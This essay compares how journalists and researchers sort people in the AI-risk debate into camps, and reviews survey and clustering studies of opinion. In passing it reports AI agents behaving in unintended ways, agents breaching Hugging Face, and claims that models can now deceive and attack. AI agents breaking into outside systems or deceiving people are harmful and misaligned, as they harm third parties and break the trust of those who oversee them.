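The statement about a future without humans shows how much wording can change an answer. One respondent imagined that a future run by AI alone had a 1% chance of being great and a human future had a 40% chance, and that either would otherwise be mediocre. On those beliefs, the chance that the AI future is at least as good as the human one is about 60%, which combines the 1% chance that it is great with the 59% chance that both are mediocre (99% × 60%). The chance that the AI future is great is only 1%. The respondent's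 mark on the grid would therefore depend heavily on which of these two probabilities the statement was about.

The grid also leaves out some questions, as Bensinger acknowledged when he called it a conversation starter. One respondent wanted to add a question about whom a safe AI would be "aligned to", which is the question of who would have power. Without that question, someone who fears that a single company will control a perfectly obedient superintelligence can fill in every row without mentioning that fear.

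Numbers also need explanation. In an earlier survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One was about the danger from too little technical safety research, and the other about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. He received 44 replies and warned that respondents had attached many caveats that the totals did not capture. Tang's answer about 2100 would have looked like an error in any such total.

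### When a reader needs few groups

Long said he kept the number of camps small, even at the risk of oversimplifying, because his audience was friends and family. A dozen statements with probabilities would not have helped them, because a newcomer has no estimate of when AI will surpass the best scientists and does not yet know why the date matters.

Long also showed where the camps fail. When a friend who had read a draft asked which camp he was in, he realized that he did not know and that "it depends on which day you ask me". His three positions could accurately describe the arguments even if he moved among them from week to week, but they would then be a poor description of him.

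Camps are the better tool for someone who is new to the argument or wants to understand the institutions involved. A newcomer watching a panel needs to know why two critics of AI are attacking each other, and three camp names with a sentence on each will explain that faster than a grid of beliefs. Camps also carry information that a grid leaves out, such as who goes to whose conferences and why one side assumes the other is acting in bad faith. Bristow and colleagues noted that the ethics and alignment communities grew out of different academic disciplines, have different norms and often have not dealt with each other much.

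Separate questions work better than camps for judging a particular person, telling whether a disagreement is about facts or values, or deciding what evidence would change someone's mind. A legislator choosing witnesses should ask each one how hard AI is to make safe and whom they want to control it, because one "doomer" may want a public laboratory and another a worldwide ban. An editor who wants a real debate about extinction should ask these questions too, or risk inviting a pair like LeCun and Mitchell, who take the same side for conflicting reasons.

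Bristow and colleagues thought camps could also do damage. Political scientists have found that conflicts are more likely to escalate when opinions sort into mutually exclusive groups, and Bristow and colleagues feared that stereotypes about AI could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. People with unusual combinations of views help to prevent this, because they can agree publicly with the other side and make its views easier to understand. Bristow and colleagues drew this lesson from disputes over climate change and Covid, and had no measurements showing that sorting people into camps had hardened opinion about AI. Their concern is still a reason to print the questions next to the names of the camps. Long could have kept his three camps and added Schubert's two questions above them, which would have given his friends about two more sentences to read. A reader like the climate worker could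 then have started with the questions without having to choose a side.

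## People the maps misplace

Mapmakers put famous people in camps without asking them. The table below shows where five maps place eight such people: Altman, Amodei, Hoffman, LeCun, Bengio, Mitchell, Musk and Steve Bannon, the populist strategist. Three of the maps date from 2023: the Washington Post's guide in ITPro Today, Long's *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, and Sanders and Schneier's essay on Schneier on Security. The other two date from September 2026: an AFP article in The Standard (2026) and a New York Times map of executives and politicians, which also appeared as Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. A blank cell means the mapmaker did not put the person in a camp.

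| | Washington Post, 2023 | Long, 2023 | Sanders and Schneier, 2023 | AFP, 2026 | New York Times, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AGI believers | boosters (a tentative later addition) | warriors | cautious middle | shifted |
| Amodei | | | | doomers | slow down |
| Hoffman | | boosters | warriors | | |
| LeCun | | boosters | | accelerationists | |
| Bengio | | doomers | doomsayers | doomers | |
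| Mitchell | | realists | | | |
| Musk | AI safety, as a donor; AGI believers, as an investor | | doomsayers | | shifted |
| Bannon | | | | | |

Twenty-two of the forty cells are blank. Some are blank for a good reason, since the Times covered only executives and politicians, which left out scientists like Bengio. Others are harder to explain. AFP names Musk twice in its passage on the doomers, as an early OpenAI investor who distrusted Google and as a signer of the March 2023 letter, but never says whether he is a doomer.

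Altman is the only person on all five maps, and each gives him a different label. Bengio's three placings agree. The mapmakers asked different questions, so a difference in labels is not in itself an error. Finding errors requires comparing each placing with what the person has said and done.

### Company heads who warn about AI

Altman has called AI dangerous since at least 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. In an essay quoted in NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*, he wrote that developing superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In February 2023, according to ITPro Today, he wrote that the benefits of AGI were so great that he did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Three months later he signed the extinction statement.

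These statements are compatible. Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous, valuable and impossible to stop has a reason to want a hand in building it. One of Long's readers told him he had left out a very important group, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and summed up their view as "AI is risky, but if we get it right it will save us all". The reader thought this was the most confusing argument for the public, because calling AI very risky and then building it fast sounds insane. Yudkowsky's claim that it is dangerous to build something smarter than yourself is much easier to follow.

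Newcomers therefore needed more help with this argument than with the others, but none of the 2023 maps had a camp for it. The Post reported Altman's excitement about AGI. Sanders and Schneier described his commercial interest in regulation but did not mention that he had signed the same extinction statement as Hinton and Bengio, whom they called doomsayers. They noted that many doomsayers were developing AI "full steam ahead", but treated this only as proof that a pause was unrealistic.

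Amodei is harder to place because AFP named him as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry, yet he has criticized doomerism himself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he published a 38-page essay in which he argued that doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often used exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He also complained that people had since swung too far toward talking about opportunity, and warned that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

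His later essays combine the same two views. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that building it too fast was reckless. He said Anthropic had looked for "a middle way" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that competitors would copy its safety practices. AFP had a middle camp, but put in it companies that it thought were avoiding a political fight. Its placement of Amodei is defensible on policy, since he was asking for a slowdown that month, but misleading about his expectations for AI.

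The label also affects how readers judge Amodei's conduct. AFP added that people denounce his stance as hypocritical because his company builds the technology he warns about. If he thought disaster was nearly certain whatever anyone did, building AI would be hard to defend. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so on his view a careful builder reduces the danger.

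The strongest objection to Amodei's position is that its premise may be false. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the premise more than he argues for it, and that nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thought Anthropic's best practices were still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The two disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, but readers who know Amodei only as a doomer who sells AI will think the dispute is about his honesty.

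### LeCun and Mitchell

Both mapmakers who placed LeCun put him in a camp with Andreessen. LeCun comes last under the subheading "Build, build, build" in the version of AFP's text in Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AFP's only reason is that he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger as overblown. That makes him a risk skeptic, but AFP describes accelerationists as people who believe technology is inevitable and beneficial, make their fortunes from it and oppose regulation. LeCun shares their optimism about AI's benefits, but AFP gives no evidence that he fits the rest of that description.

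LeCun disagrees with many accelerationists about the technology. He told The Hub in 2023 that he expects researchers to replace language models with something else. AFP put him directly after Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that run those models, but an investor who believed LeCun would have less reason to spend billions on making the models larger. A reader who took him for a typical accelerationist would also expect him to predict AGI soon, as Long mistakenly did.

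Long's classification of Mitchell as a realist raises a different problem. He wrote that in the Munk Debate she questioned whether AI could pose an existential threat in the near term. After the debate he heard an interview in which, by his account, she acknowledged that existential risk was possible but gave it a lower priority than other issues. Long did not say when she gave the interview, so it is not evidence that she changed her mind. What he heard also fits her refusal, before the debate, to predict AI's distant future.

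Long's own scheme placed Mitchell correctly, because he sorted people by whether they thought existential risk should be a priority now, and she did not. The debate made her view look more extreme, because the motion said that AI research poses an existential threat and each speaker had to take a side. That format puts people who think a threat is possible but remote on the same team as people who think it is absurd. If Bengio is right about LeCun's view, none of the four speakers ruled out extinction by AI.

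### Views that have no camp

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Berkman Klein Center's *ai normal technology* (2025) quotes their complaint that utopian and dystopian predictions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They think doomers and accelerationists both make this mistake.

AFP's map has no place for the two Princeton researchers, who reject both the doomers' premise and the accelerationists' promise and are not a company trying to stay out of a political fight. Justen left them out too, because they lack the conferences and funding that his definition of a tribe requires, but he called theirs a "canonical view" that others use to explain their own positions. The safety-minded team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, wrote an article with them about where the two groups agree and disagree.

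Justen's rule favors views that have wealthy supporters. He also left out university researchers, many of whom doubt that AGI is near, because, he said, they lack a shared, passionate ideology. He noted that 71% of new AI PhDs now go to industry and only 20% to universities, a change he attributed to money. The rule is reasonable for a guide to organized power, but readers who use his guide to learn which opinions exist will underestimate how many informed people doubt that AGI is near. NPR's guide has an entry for Narayanan and Kapoor, so a short guide can include them.

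Bannon is missing from all five maps. That mattered little in 2023, but by 2025 he had become a leading opponent of the tech right. According to Justen, in July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, and his allies tried to punish states that regulated AI. Bannon fought the measure alongside Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it failed 99 to 1. A second attempt that November also failed. When Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable".

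His reasons do not match any of AFP's poles. Justen puts him in the MAGA Base, which distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs, children, the family and religion. Someone with these concerns might want stricter limits on AI than Amodei does without expecting it to kill anyone. Schlott reports in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* that Bannon and Sanders both attended a "Pro-Human Conference" hosted by Max Tegmark in September 2026. A map that sorted people by how much they worry about extinction would probably have put Tegmark in a different camp from many of his guests.

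The Times did notice the populist alliance, and wrote that left and right agreed on little besides reining in AI. But it listed the politicians under two headings, "Regulate" and "Don't Regulate". The first includes Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, a moratorium on new data centers and a one-time 50% tax on leading AI firms. It also includes John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, who told a reporter that he favored a "light touch". The heading is literally true of Thune, who was helping to write a bill with guardrails for the riskiest models, but he would vote against nearly everything Sanders proposed.

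Schlott found a similar problem when she moderated a conversation between Tegmark, whom she called a doomer, and the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni, whom she called an optimist. Both men thought governments should regulate AI, so Etzioni would also fit under "Regulate". But he said he was "terrified" of what politicians would do when fear led them to regulate something they did not understand.

### Splits inside the doomer pole

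People who work on AI risk have drawn more detailed maps of their own side, and some of these show how many different views the word "doomer" covers. The AI safety researcher Aryeh Englander divides opinion on existential risk into doomers, worriers and dismissers. His doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, often with estimates above 95%. Many of them believe that general intelligence has a single key ingredient, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. They expect an AI that acquires it, perhaps by accident, to surpass people almost at once, because it works at digital speed and can copy itself. They think safety methods tested on weaker systems would then fail, so the only protection is to stop AI development until someone has solved the problem. Other doomers reach the same conclusion because they expect AGI to arrive before safety researchers can finish their work.

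Worriers find that story plausible but are less sure of it, or they fear other disasters, such as terrorists using AI or the collapse of democracy. Englander guessed that most people working on AGI safety or policy were worriers. In his scheme, Yudkowsky is a doomer and Amodei, who has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, is a worrier. AFP listed both as doomers.

By Englander's account, members of his middle group put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from less than 0.1% to more than 90%. Some of them think that building more advanced AI is the only way to learn how to control it, and others consider this reckless. His dismissers are also mixed, and include people who think AGI is far away, people who think control will be easy (where he tentatively put LeCun), people who dislike every proposed remedy, and a few who would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Splitting one pole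 on a map describes Yudkowsky and Amodei better, but the new poles still contain similar splits.

In 2025 Tegmark wrote that people in AI safety had divided into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race at all. The racing camp usually argues that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, and that its members' own company or country should get there first. The other camp replies that nobody could control superintelligence, or that it would lead to tyranny. Tegmark thought the racing camp tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while his own camp wanted binding standards like those for medicines, with no superintelligence until it could meet them.

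His evidence was two public statements. Members of both groups, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025 Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a statement against superintelligence, and none did. This is decent evidence about the chief executives, who had little to fear from an employer, but weaker evidence about their staff. An employee of one top company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not worried about his career, so the list of signers undercounts the people who agree with the statement.

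Tegmark campaigns for one of his two camps, and Amodei would object to his description of the other. Amodei presents Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top" in safety practices. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the strategy, agrees that this phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he says Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can influence the industry, and that this encourages others to race. Tegmark's distinction therefore describes what Anthropic does accurately but leaves out its reasons.

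Justen describes how this disagreement divides the safety camp. People close to Yudkowsky see Anthropic as another company advancing a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one. People close to the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, tend to see it as the cautious company that may prevent a disaster. They argue that only a company at the frontier can do certain safety research, push its rivals into better commitments and warn governments in time. Justen also notes that Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, and that the foundation's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. He discloses that the foundation funds his employer. A legislator who knows only that a witness comes from "AI safety" can't tell whether the witness thinks Anthropic should exist.

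### The statements of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his call to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman agreed on X the same day, and Musk posted, "Dario is right." Readers of the older maps had good reason to be surprised, because Long and the Post had grouped Altman with enthusiasts, and Musk had founded an AI company and joined an administration that opposed regulation.

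Amodei's proposal is narrower than a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, with government help where the law prevents such coordination. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

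Altman accepted the first step and said OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused training on its newest model for just over two weeks after its agents behaved in unintended ways. Altman also wrote that companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk proposed nothing, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply was a full endorsement of the plan and that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to expand.

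The Times put Amodei under "Slow down" and created a group called "Shifted" for Altman and Musk. Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also supported Amodei that week, with reservations, and the Times put both "In the middle". It therefore spread five executives who had just backed slower development across three groups. The newspaper was presumably weighing their whole records, which is sensible. But "Shifted" describes a person's past, so readers can't tell from it what Altman or Musk now wants.

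Altman seems to have changed his mind, though about less than the label implies. According to Business Standard, he signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, argued by mid-2025 that progress would be gradual and manageable, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down. His agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face in between. He had also feared superhuman AI in 2015. He changed his view of how soon trouble would come and how well companies could handle it, and none of the three 2023 maps would have shown such a change.

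Musk's stated opinion hardly changed, but his conduct did. He has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at roughly 10% to 20%, the same range Hinton gives, and he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Soon after signing, he started his own AI company. The Post reported that some people had already suggested he wanted the pause so that he could catch up. A mapmaker would have classed him as a doomer throughout based on his statements, but as an accelerationist from 2023 on based on where he put his money. Three words on X are not enough to show that the two are now consistent.

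Amodei gave the best argument that a person can change policy recommendations without changing camp. According to The Indian Express, he said that the models of 2023 were too weak to work as coherent agents or to deceive or attack anyone to a significant degree. By 2026, he argued, AI was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents could do. Someone who thinks companies should slow down once AI can do serious harm would therefore oppose a pause in 2023 and ask for a slowdown in 2026. Faction maps record the recommendation but not the condition behind it, so this person seems to change sides when the condition is met.

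Amodei gave this account after the fact, and it doesn't prove he had set such a condition in 2023. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while others thought its proposal was "nowhere near enough". But Amodei had already written in his January essay that the danger was growing closer, which counts against a sudden conversion.

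People did change their positions in September 2026, but more on timing and policy than on basic belief. The maps wrongly treated support for building AI as a sign that a person had little fear of it. Tegmark's division held up better than most that month. Amodei moved toward the binding rules that Tegmark associates with his own camp, asking for limits on speed and, in November, setting out principles for legislation. But he kept building more powerful AI, so he was still on the other side of the question that Tegmark thought most important.

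### Which errors a small map must make

It seems fair to call a misplacement careless if the mapmaker could have fixed it with one clause, without adding another camp. AFP could have written that LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction but doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. It could also have said where it thought Musk stood. Sanders and Schneier could have mentioned that Altman had signed the extinction statement and still argued that his interests mattered more.

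Other errors come with any small number of poles. Anyone who shares a pole with Yudkowsky will be less certain of disaster than he is, and dividing the pole only moves the boundary, as Englander's worriers show. Three or four labels also cannot describe a policy that depends on future events, so mapmakers will keep misplacing people like Amodei when events change. Printing the date beside each placement would at least warn readers that it may be out of date.

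AFP's three-pole guide gives one pole to companies but leaves out Bannon, Narayanan and Kapoor. No short guide can include everyone, but readers could not have guessed these three people's views from the other entries. One sentence naming the omitted views would have been enough to fix this.

Some camps cause errors because nearly everyone could belong to them. Sanders and Schneier identified "warriors" partly by their talk of competition with China. Justen left "China hawks" off his list because safety advocates and the tech right both promise to beat China, but by opposite means. Safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips, while the tech right wants to sell them so that the world depends on American technology. Amodei and Huang have clashed publicly over this, yet a reader who sorted people by their talk of competition would have put them in the same camp.

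The Post avoided one of these problems in April 2023 by placing Musk in two camps and briefly explaining why. It named him under AI safety because he was the biggest donor to the institute behind the pause letter, and under AGI believers because he had invested in DeepMind and brought the idea of AGI to OpenAI's other founders.

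## Whether measured opinions fall into camps

A division into camps could misplace Altman, LeCun and Bannon and still describe most other people well. To check whether it does, researchers have to collect opinions from many people, ideally without naming the camps first, and see whether those opinions form groups.

Measured opinions could follow one of three patterns. People might form distinct groups with few people in between, as the division into camps implies. They might spread along a single range from calm to alarmed, with most of them somewhere in the middle. Or their answers to different questions might be nearly unrelated, so that knowing someone's view on extinction would barely help predict their view on job losses. The first two patterns are easy to confuse, because anyone can divide a range into four parts and name each one.

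### Five clusters of commentators

*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find camps among people who argue about AI. Brooks started with about 50 accounts on X that he considered focused on high-quality discussion. He added the accounts they followed, then the accounts those followed, and ranked each one by its standing in this network. An AI system checked the last 1,000 posts of each account to exclude people who were popular for other reasons. Brooks also removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. He then collected about 400,000 posts written since March 2023 by the top 740 or so accounts, and grouped the accounts by AI-written summaries of their views.

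| Cluster | Its view, in brief | Nearest usual pole |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is 5 to 10 years away and could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can manage the danger while development continues | doomer, loosely |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so only an international moratorium is responsible | doomer |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power, data and better algorithms lead to AGI, and developers can solve safety by testing and releasing | accelerationist |
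| Open Source Democratizers | A few closed laboratories holding AI power is the real danger, so developers should release models openly | none |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models will not grow into AGI, and present harms deserve more attention | ethicist and capability skeptic |

The split within the safety side is the best supported of these divisions. Justen, Englander and Tegmark used different evidence, but all drew a similar line by hand between people who would build powerful AI carefully and people who would stop.

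Open-source advocates get a cluster of their own. Most sorting schemes would have to split them between two camps, because they resist licensing as accelerationists do and fear concentrated corporate power as ethicists do. LeCun would probably fit better with them than with Andreessen, since Meta, his employer at the time of the Munk Debate, released its Llama models for others to use.

The merger of ethicists with capability skeptics is less certain. The cluster combines roboticists who think intelligence needs a body with critics of labor exploitation, and the two groups may not agree about much else. Justen also calls the ethics camp "Bluesky AI", which suggests that many ethicists now argue on a different platform. If Brooks's sample contained only a few of them, the clustering could easily have put them with the nearest larger set of accounts.

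The 50 starting accounts raise a similar doubt about the rest. Brooks called his subject the "AI in-group", and people tend to follow accounts they find interesting, so a starting list that leaned toward AI safety would have produced a sample that did too. The method would then have found finer divisions among safety people simply because the sample had more of them. The limit on followers also removed Altman and Musk, two of the people mapmakers place most often.

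Even with a perfect sample, the five clusters might not be distinct groups. An AI system summarizing someone's views will tend to describe a coherent outlook whether or not the person's posts had one, which could make accounts within a cluster look more alike than they are. The post presenting the clusters doesn't report how many accounts each one held or how far apart they were.

Brooks and Dupuis also had an AI system compare 19 well-known essays and scenarios about the future of AI. The comparison identified five disputes: whether progress will be fast or slow, whether the main existential risk is a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of power, whether AI will bring economic abundance or collapse, whether the United States should lead a centralized effort, and whether the alignment problem is solvable. This gives some support to the critics who prefer separate questions to camps, but Brooks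 and Dupuis did not test which combinations of positions the writers hold.

### Which beliefs go together among experts

A survey avoids some of these problems because respondents state their own views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% responded, and his sample was 111 people. He had an AI model extract the most common objections to AI safety from 42 interviews another researcher had conducted with experts. He turned these into nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and respondents rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5.

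Field then drew a network linking any two answers with a correlation of at least 0.25, and the answers formed two sets of beliefs. The first, which he called "AI as a controllable tool", includes the beliefs that future AIs have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", includes the beliefs that advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who leaned toward the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer terms from safety research.

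He concluded that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". However, he grouped statements, which does not show that people fall into groups. A correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, which leaves a lot of room for mixed views. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement from the agent view, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, a statement from the tool view. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

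A person can reasonably think that a risk gets too much attention and still want somebody to work on it, which is roughly how Long described Mitchell's position. Field's results fit a spectrum from "tool" to "agent", with many experts in between, at least as well as they fit two camps.

The survey is more informative about the two kinds of skeptic. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The second opinion correlated strongly with several of the others, so in this sample doubting the technology and doubting the danger tended to go together. Capability skepticism was also common among the academics, who gave the statement about existing methods an average of 2.40 out of 5, compared with 3.57 from the safety researchers. Justen's guide left academics out and therefore missed a fairly widespread opinion.

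Field acknowledged most of his study's weaknesses, including the low response rate and the chance that people already interested in safety were more likely to reply. The sample included very few safety researchers, apparently only seven, since every average he gives for them is a multiple of one seventh. The nine statements also all dealt with AGI, catastrophe or the status of AI systems, so ethicists could not use them to express their main concern. Some respondents raised it in the comments instead, including one who wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

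### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the reasons people give for their opinions. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Their source was transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several AI models together to extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises supporting each one.

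The models sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. Speakers often leave out a step, so the models also supplied any premise an argument needed to make sense. About three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one added premise.

Koçak and colleagues then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic, even if the speakers had never met. Where the conclusions clashed, they used the models to look for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

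That pair was typical of the debate about extinction. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, and values only 11%. In the debate about jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half, because speakers mostly disputed whether AI would create new work as earlier technologies had. In the debate about AI companions, values accounted for about a third. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that a relationship with a chatbot was what lonely people need, though he did not dispute the evidence that one can reduce loneliness. That debate had only 65 optimistic or pessimistic conclusions, too few to show reliably that values played a larger role than usual.

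These results are evidence against the idea that doomers and their opponents mainly want different things. They support Schubert's chart, whose two questions are both forecasts, over Murray's, which sorts people partly by their appetite for risk. One objection is that people seldom state their values in an interview, and Koçak and colleagues did find that speakers had left 42% of the value premises unstated. They replied that the models had recovered these premises, and that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, had also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causes. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Their check covered what the speakers had argued, but not the separate step of deciding where two arguments diverged, which also depended on the models' judgment.

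The study can't show how many camps there are, because it sorted every conclusion into optimistic, neutral or pessimistic before comparing them. It does show that extinction divides the podcast's guests into two sides, while AI companionship hardly does. Only 16 of the 209 conclusions about extinction were neutral, and 82% of the opposing pairs contradicted each other. A third of the conclusions about companions were neutral, and only 26% of the pairs contradicted each other.

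But the reasoning varies within each side. The models found 70 causal stories behind the conclusions about extinction. The leading pessimistic one, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals has no place for people, came from 12 speakers. Ten optimists saw no believable route to superintelligence in the near term, while others argued that AI lacks the drives evolution gave humans because people design it. The first argument is capability skepticism and the second is risk skepticism. Both count as optimism here, just as a debate once put LeCun and Mitchell on the same team.

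The study also leaves out the quarrel between doomers and ethicists, since both are pessimists, though about different things. The podcast data could help show whether a single scale of optimism describes the guests. It might if those who feared extinction were usually gloomy about jobs as well, but not if they were often cheerful about jobs. Koçak and colleagues compared speakers within each topic, which does not answer that question.

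### Four labels in a questionnaire

The only figures that use the names from a faction map come from the consulting firm McKinsey. Its *From doom to zoom in AI* takes its four groups from Hoffman's book and reports a survey of 3,002 American employees in October and November 2024. Each group corresponds to a statement about generative AI, which writes text and makes images. The table compares McKinsey's statements with Hoffman's definitions.

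| Label | Hoffman's definition, in brief | McKinsey's statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | In the worst case, a superintelligence with the wrong goals might destroy humanity | "Gen AI will not align with human values, regardless of deployment method" | 4% |
| Gloomer | Fear of extinction distracts people from job losses, disinformation and bias | "Above all else, gen AI needs to be closely monitored and controlled" | 37% |
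| Bloomer | AI can speed progress if people develop it mindfully | "Gen AI needs to be developed iteratively and with a diverse range of inputs" | 39% |
| Zoomer | The gains will greatly exceed the risks | "Gen AI development should be entrusted to developers to maximize speed" | 20% |

The 4% of employees whom McKinsey counts as doomers believe that today's technology will not share human values, whatever anyone does, so the figure does not measure how many fear that AI could destroy humanity. Hoffman's doomers believe that something terrible might happen with a future superintelligence. Hinton, whose estimate of the risk is well short of certainty, would probably reject McKinsey's statement and choose close monitoring and control. McKinsey would then count him as a gloomer, although Hoffman's gloomers think that fears like Hinton's are a distraction.

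People from several poles would agree with the gloomer statement. Amodei wants outside evaluators to monitor AI companies, and Gebru wants governments to control them. The statement doesn't mention jobs, disinformation or bias, so the 37% could include people who worry about any of these or none of them.

The gloomer and bloomer statements are also compatible, since someone could easily want developers to proceed step by step, listen to many kinds of people and accept close supervision. Respondents had to choose which matters more because of the words "above all else". These two groups make up 76% of the sample, so a small change in wording might move a large share of employees from one to the other. Changing "will not" to "might not" in the doomer statement would presumably attract many more people to it too.

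McKinsey's other results look more like a single scale of enthusiasm. It asked employees about six matters, including how comfortable they were with the results of generative AI and whether they planned to use it more in their personal lives. Doomers generally agreed least and zoomers most. Only 16% of doomers said they were extensively familiar with the technology, compared with 67% of zoomers. These results may help an employer who wants staff to try new tools, but they are of little use for understanding the debate Hoffman described.

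### The public

Rafe, Baitullah and Das did not start with any labels in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026). The three engineers wanted to know how worries about AI relate to worries about road safety, and used answers that 5,255 American adults gave the Pew Research Center in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. Three more asked whether people felt excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation went far enough.

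Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that each person belongs to one hidden group and that, within a group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. A computer then searches for the group sizes and typical answers that make the real responses most likely. It will find as many groups as the researchers request, so they usually choose the number with the lowest score. The score falls as the groups fit the data better, but includes a penalty for each group added. If the public consisted of four distinct groups, the score should be lowest at four.

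The score kept falling as the number of groups grew, from 114,064 for one group to 98,939 for four and 97,584 for seven, the largest number Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the improvements became smaller after that and because one group in the five-group version contained only 1.5% of the sample.

The largest group, the Concerned Pragmatists, made up 43% of adults and tended to answer "very concerned" to all six questions about risks. The 29% in Extreme Alarm tended to answer "extremely concerned" to all six, and the 17.5% called Moderate Skeptics answered "somewhat concerned". The remaining 11%, the AI Ambivalent, gave scattered answers and were the most excited about AI.

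Rafe and colleagues' results suggest that at least three of their four groups lie along one line from low to high concern, because these groups differ mainly in whether people said "somewhat", "very" or "extremely". They nevertheless concluded that Americans form qualitatively different groups. A line would also explain why the score kept improving, because a method that can only find groups has to divide a line into short pieces, and more pieces describe it better. The method also assumes that answers within a group are unrelated, but for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, answers remained related after the computer had sorted people into groups. Rafe and colleagues attributed this to questions that shared the same answer scale, which they considered harmless.

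People in Extreme Alarm also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as more serious than other people did. Rafe and colleagues took this as evidence of a general outlook on risk. It could also mean that some people choose the strongest answer to almost any question, in which case the groups partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

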